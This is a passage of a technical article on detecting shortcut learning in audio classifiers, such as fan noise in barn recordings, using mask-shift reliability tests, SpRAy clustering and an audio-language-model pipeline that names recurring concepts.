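| High reliability | The classifiers depend on something that changes during the clip, such as a cough or a click | The masks agree on an event that matters little to the prediction |
| Low reliability | The classifiers may depend on a constant sound | The masks may be noisy, or the classifiers may have other cues to fall back on |

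Low reliability with high fidelity is the warning sign, and the developer can use it to choose which clips to examine by listening to them or changing their background. Even in those clips the sound may be harmless, for example if the classifiers subtract the fan noise to detect the birds better.

### Steady signs of disease and brief artifacts

The time-shift test treats every constant sound as an artifact, so it would reject the whine of a worn bearing. Signs of disease can be nearly constant too. Adebayo and colleagues' recordings of unhealthy birds include coughs, snores and rales (rattling breaths). In a barn with many sick birds, these sounds could overlap and fill most of a clip. If they filled 90% of it, the reliability score would be at most 0.27, so the score could fall as an outbreak spread.

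Brief artifacts cause the opposite error. Suppose a faulty microphone adds a click to the clips of sick birds, and the click lasts a twentieth of a second, or 5 of the 500 frames. If it covers all 128 frequency rows and all four masks mark exactly those cells, the false discovery rate is about 0.002 and the reliability score is 0.998. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest shifting masks in frequency as well as in time.

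By the formula above, a click that covers every frequency row would fail a frequency-shift test, because sliding it up or down changes nothing. A cough that covers half the rows would have a rate of 0.125 and pass, but so would a click that covers half the rows. A fan's narrow hum would also pass, so a developer would have to require that a sound pass both the time-shift and frequency-shift tests.

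The experiment with added noise was also an easier test than a real barn would provide. The noise was present in every unhealthy recording and no healthy one. Real fan noise would match the label only some of the time, and different networks might rely on it to different degrees. The added noise was also high-pitched, while the fans in the Mississippi barn overlapped in pitch with the calls of grown birds. A mask on the shared frequencies would contain both sounds, and the test cannot separate them. Madabushi and colleagues say the added noise has limited realism, and note that research on animal disease has no standard collection of recordings with known artifacts.

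## Naming the evidence that recurs across a class

The time-shift test and most explanation methods score one clip at a time. A mask that marks the hum in a single clip could be due to chance or a mistake by the explanation method, but if masks mark it in most clips of one class, the classifier has probably learned a rule. If a method wrongly marks the hum in 10% of the clips that contain it, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it marks the hum in ten or more of 30 such clips is about 1 in 2,200.

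A reassuring mask is equally weak evidence. Delzer and Bender point out that some explanations look valid only because the input doesn't contain the misleading feature. On the Tennessee timer schedule, 88% of five-second clips contain no fan noise, so a developer who checks ten random clips has more than a one in four chance of finding no fan noise in any of them.

Conclusions from a few examples may also fail on a larger scale. An earlier study of fake-speech detection examined 100 random recordings and suggested that the signs of forgery were in the vowels. Grinberg and colleagues checked this by averaging the importance of each type of sound over whole collections. In fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019, unstressed vowels were the most important speech sounds, but in a collection of public figures' voices, all vowels mattered about equally. The quietest parts of fake speech were the most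 important in one collection and the least important in the other. The two collections agreed only for genuine recordings, where the non-speech parts were most important.

But averaging doesn't correct a biased explanation method. Over the same ASVspoof recordings, one method gave more importance to speech and another gave more to non-speech. Someone also has to choose the categories beforehand, so an average cannot reveal a cue that nobody thought of.

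### Grouping similar explanations

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to find recurring patterns without such categories. It works as follows:

1. Compute an importance map for every example of a class, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and use these links to sort the maps into groups. This is called spectral clustering.
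4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues, a list of numbers that describes how the maps are linked.
5. Show the groups to a person.

If the maps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups have a few weak links, so four eigenvalues would be close to zero and the fifth would be clearly larger.

For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which was mostly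 plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

The tag probably formed two groups because its position depends on the shape of the picture, and SpRAy compares maps position by position. On spectrograms, this comparison would group constant sounds more easily than brief ones. A fan occupies the same rows and all the columns in every clip, so its maps would overlap. Maps of two coughs at different moments would not overlap, but averaging the maps over time first would solve this.

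*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, so a person can look for groups.

### A harder test of clustering

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on pictures with several kinds of misleading feature. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures, and the feature matched the class so closely that the smallest groups contained only ten. They wanted SpRAy to sort the pictures by whether the feature was present, because many methods for correcting a classifier need that information.

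SpRAy sorted the pictures almost perfectly when the feature was a bright or dark background. It did much worse with a watermark whose opacity varied between pictures. It sorted 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only six had one. Delzer and Bender got no usable groups when the feature was a person's gender.

Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots. Even then, they had to try many settings, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the feature could repeat the result. Some groups formed around accidental features instead, such as a black bar across a few tissue images. These features may also have been shortcuts, but the study did not test them.

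These conditions were severe, and sorting every picture correctly is harder than noticing that a shortcut exists. Still, a fan whose loudness varies between clips is more like the watermark of varying opacity than a tag that is either present or absent.

### From marked segments to words

Clustering leaves a person to work out what the examples in a group have in common, which takes longer with sound than with pictures. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, by Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, describes a pipeline that puts the common element into words:

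1. Score the importance of each 100-millisecond segment of a clip, using the random-forest version of LIME.
2. Keep the top tenth of the segments and replace the rest with silence.
3. Ask six audio-language models, which take sound as input and produce text, to describe what remains.
4. For each of the six, give a language model the descriptions of 30 clips per class and ask for five concepts. Each concept must recur in several clips and be absent from the other classes. The language model merges synonyms.
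5. Keep a concept if at least three of the six sets contain an equivalent one.

Like LIME itself, the pipeline needs only the classifier's outputs. Requiring agreement is meant to remove sounds that a single audio-language model has imagined.

The six models are not fully independent, however. Three belong to the Flamingo family and two to the Qwen family, so the Flamingo models alone could get a concept accepted. Some errors survived the vote. Three models mistook applause for an explosion, and four mistook a small dog's high-pitched sounds for sneezing.

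### Five pairs of sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes needed classifiers with known shortcuts to test the pipeline. From AudioSet Strong, a collection in which people have marked when each sound occurs, they chose five target sounds: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. They paired each target with a sound that often accompanies it, such as wind with birds.

For each pair, they trained two classifiers to tell the five targets apart. One learned the pair's target from clips that also contained the accompanying sound, and the other from clips without it. Clips of the other four targets were the same for both classifiers and never contained the accompanying sound. Each class had 500 clips, 50 of them for testing. The classifiers averaged their features over time, which should make a constant sound easy to learn.

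The table gives recall, here the average of two shares: target clips labelled correctly and other clips not mistaken for the target. A classifier that never chose the target would score 0.5. Each arrow runs from test clips with the accompanying sound to test clips without it:

| Target and accompanying sound | Trained with the sound | Trained without it | Extra fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 → 0.868 | 0.801 → 0.899 | 0.173 |
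| Dog, clock | 0.791 → 0.797 | 0.821 → 0.856 | 0.029 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 → 0.713 | 0.845 → 0.762 | 0.093 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 → 0.767 | 0.813 → 0.807 | 0.124 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 → 0.579 | 0.829 → 0.829 | 0.268 |

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes counted a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained with the sound had significantly lower recall when the sound was missing. This happened for every pair except dogs with clocks. The liquid classifier was barely better than guessing when there was no woman's voice in the audio.

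The last column is a further calculation from their figures. The test clips with and without the sound are different recordings, so one set may be easier. The classifier trained without the sound gives an estimate of this difference in difficulty, which the column subtracts from the fall in the other classifier's recall.

The pipeline then produced these concepts, with the number of audio-language models that agreed on each:

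| Target and accompanying sound | Classifier trained without the sound | Classifier trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | beep (4), applause (3), crowd noise (3), explosion (3) | laughter (5), applause (4) |
| Dog, clock | dog barking (6), animal sounds (3) | dog barking (6), sneezing (4), grunting (4), whimpering (4) |
| Bird, wind | bird chirping (6) | bird chirping (4), continuous sound (3) |
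| Car, male speech | car engine (4), vehicle horn (3) | male speech (5), car engine (4) |
| Liquid, female speech | water flowing (5) | speaking (4), water splashing (3) |

It named three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound". None of the classifiers trained without the accompanying sound had that sound among its concepts, but the clips explained for those classifiers apparently did not contain it, so this result offers little reassurance.

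The dog and clock pair is a better control. Its clips did contain clocks, but the classifier did not depend on them, and they did not appear in the pipeline's output. This is only one case, though, and the audio-language models might have failed to detect a quiet clock even if the classifier had used it.

The concepts "crowd noise" and "beep" were unplanned. People had tagged 21 of the 30 explained applause clips with crowd sounds and 15 with music, and music cut into short pieces can sound like a beep. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes present these concepts as evidence that the pipeline can discover unexpected shortcuts. However, they did not test whether the classifier depended on either sound, and a beep created by the cutting would not have been in the original clip.

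### Why wind became "continuous sound"

Of the five accompanying sounds, wind is the most similar to a fan. Without it, the bird classifier's recall fell by 0.176, from 0.889 to 0.713. But the classifier trained without wind also did worse on the calm clips, by 0.083, so about half of the loss may have come from those clips being harder. The remaining 0.093 is the smallest extra fall among the four learned shortcuts, and it is uncertain because each test set has 50 bird clips. Weaker reliance on wind could alone have made it less prominent in the explanations.

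The experiment does not show why the pipeline failed to name the wind. The following explanations are inferences from how the pipeline works and from related research.

Cutting the clip by time may have removed most of the evidence for wind. In the earlier barn example, the fan contributed 71% of the score, spread evenly over 50 time segments, while the cough fell in two of them. The top tenth would be those two segments and three others, and the fan would account for only 20% of their combined score. Birdsong could reduce a steady wind's share in the same way. Without birdsong, all the segments would score about the same, and the choice of which to keep would be arbitrary.

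The results only partly fit this explanation. "Bird chirping" was still the leading concept, but enough of the wind remained for three models to describe a continuous sound. Speech can also fill much of a clip, yet the pipeline named it twice. A developer could test the explanation by repeating the experiment with masks over frequency or by giving the audio-language models the uncut clips.

Audio-language models may also be worse at naming textures than events. *SCENEBench* (Iyer, Wang and Koyejo, 2026) mixed environmental sounds with speech and asked five such models to describe the result. The models mentioned any background sound in only 2.9% to 29.3% of the 4,000 clips. In most of the errors the researchers examined, the model described only the speech. One of the five, Audio Flamingo 3, is also among the six in the pipeline. It mentioned the background in 20.6% of clips without prompting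 but picked the right sound from four options in 74.2%, so it could often recognise a sound it had not mentioned.

On 20 natural recordings, the models mentioned the background in 45.0% of clips on average, compared with 13.6% for the mixtures. Iyer and colleagues suggest that the background was easier to notice because it often covered only part of a natural recording. If so, constant sounds would be harder to notice. However, the sample is tiny, many of the background sounds were events rather than textures, and newer models may do better. In the wind experiment, Audio Flamingo Next produced the concept "wind", but the other five models did not, so the vote discarded it. That model was also the only one of the six that gave the expected concept for all ten classifiers, but a developer could not have known in advance which model to trust.

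The rule against concepts shared with other classes is a less likely cause, because none of the other clips contained wind and "continuous sound" passed the filter. But traffic and running water can sound like wind, so the language model may have rejected some more specific descriptions.

The same rule could do more harm in a barn. If a fan runs in 90% of unhealthy clips and 40% of healthy ones, its noise is a useful cue for a classifier but not unique to either class. Fan noise may also appear in explanations of healthy clips because it counts against that label. A random forest's importance values don't show whether a segment raised or lowered the score. The language model would then drop fan noise because it appears in both classes. Comparing how often each concept occurs in the two classes would avoid this.

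The name "continuous sound" may be accurate. A classifier trained on windy bird recordings may not have learned anything specific to wind, and might respond the same way to rain or a fan.

### What a person still has to do

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes expect people to check the concepts. For one as vague as "continuous sound", an auditor has to listen to the clips behind it, preferably both the kept segments and the full recordings. The full recordings show whether the sound continues outside the kept segments and whether a "beep" was only created by the cutting. Counting the clips that contain the sound would also help, because the pipeline reports how many audio-language models agreed on a concept, not how many of the 30 clips supported it.

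The auditor should then compare the classifier with one trained on clean data, and explain both on the same clips. If "continuous sound" appears in the explanations of both, the explanation method or the audio-language models may be picking it up regardless of what the classifier uses. A developer with enough clean recordings would normally have trained on them, so in practice the comparison may have to rely on a small set from another barn.

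Neither step proves that the classifier depends on the sound. Proving that requires changing the background. When Lapuschkin and colleagues did the equivalent for the horse classifier, cutting the tag out of horse pictures weakened its decision, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". For the bird classifier, an auditor could add the same wind to clips of dogs and cars and count how many become "bird". Comparing each clip with and without the added wind would keep differences in difficulty between recordings from affecting the result. Repeating the test with rain and fan noise would show whether the classifier had learned wind in particular or any continuous sound.
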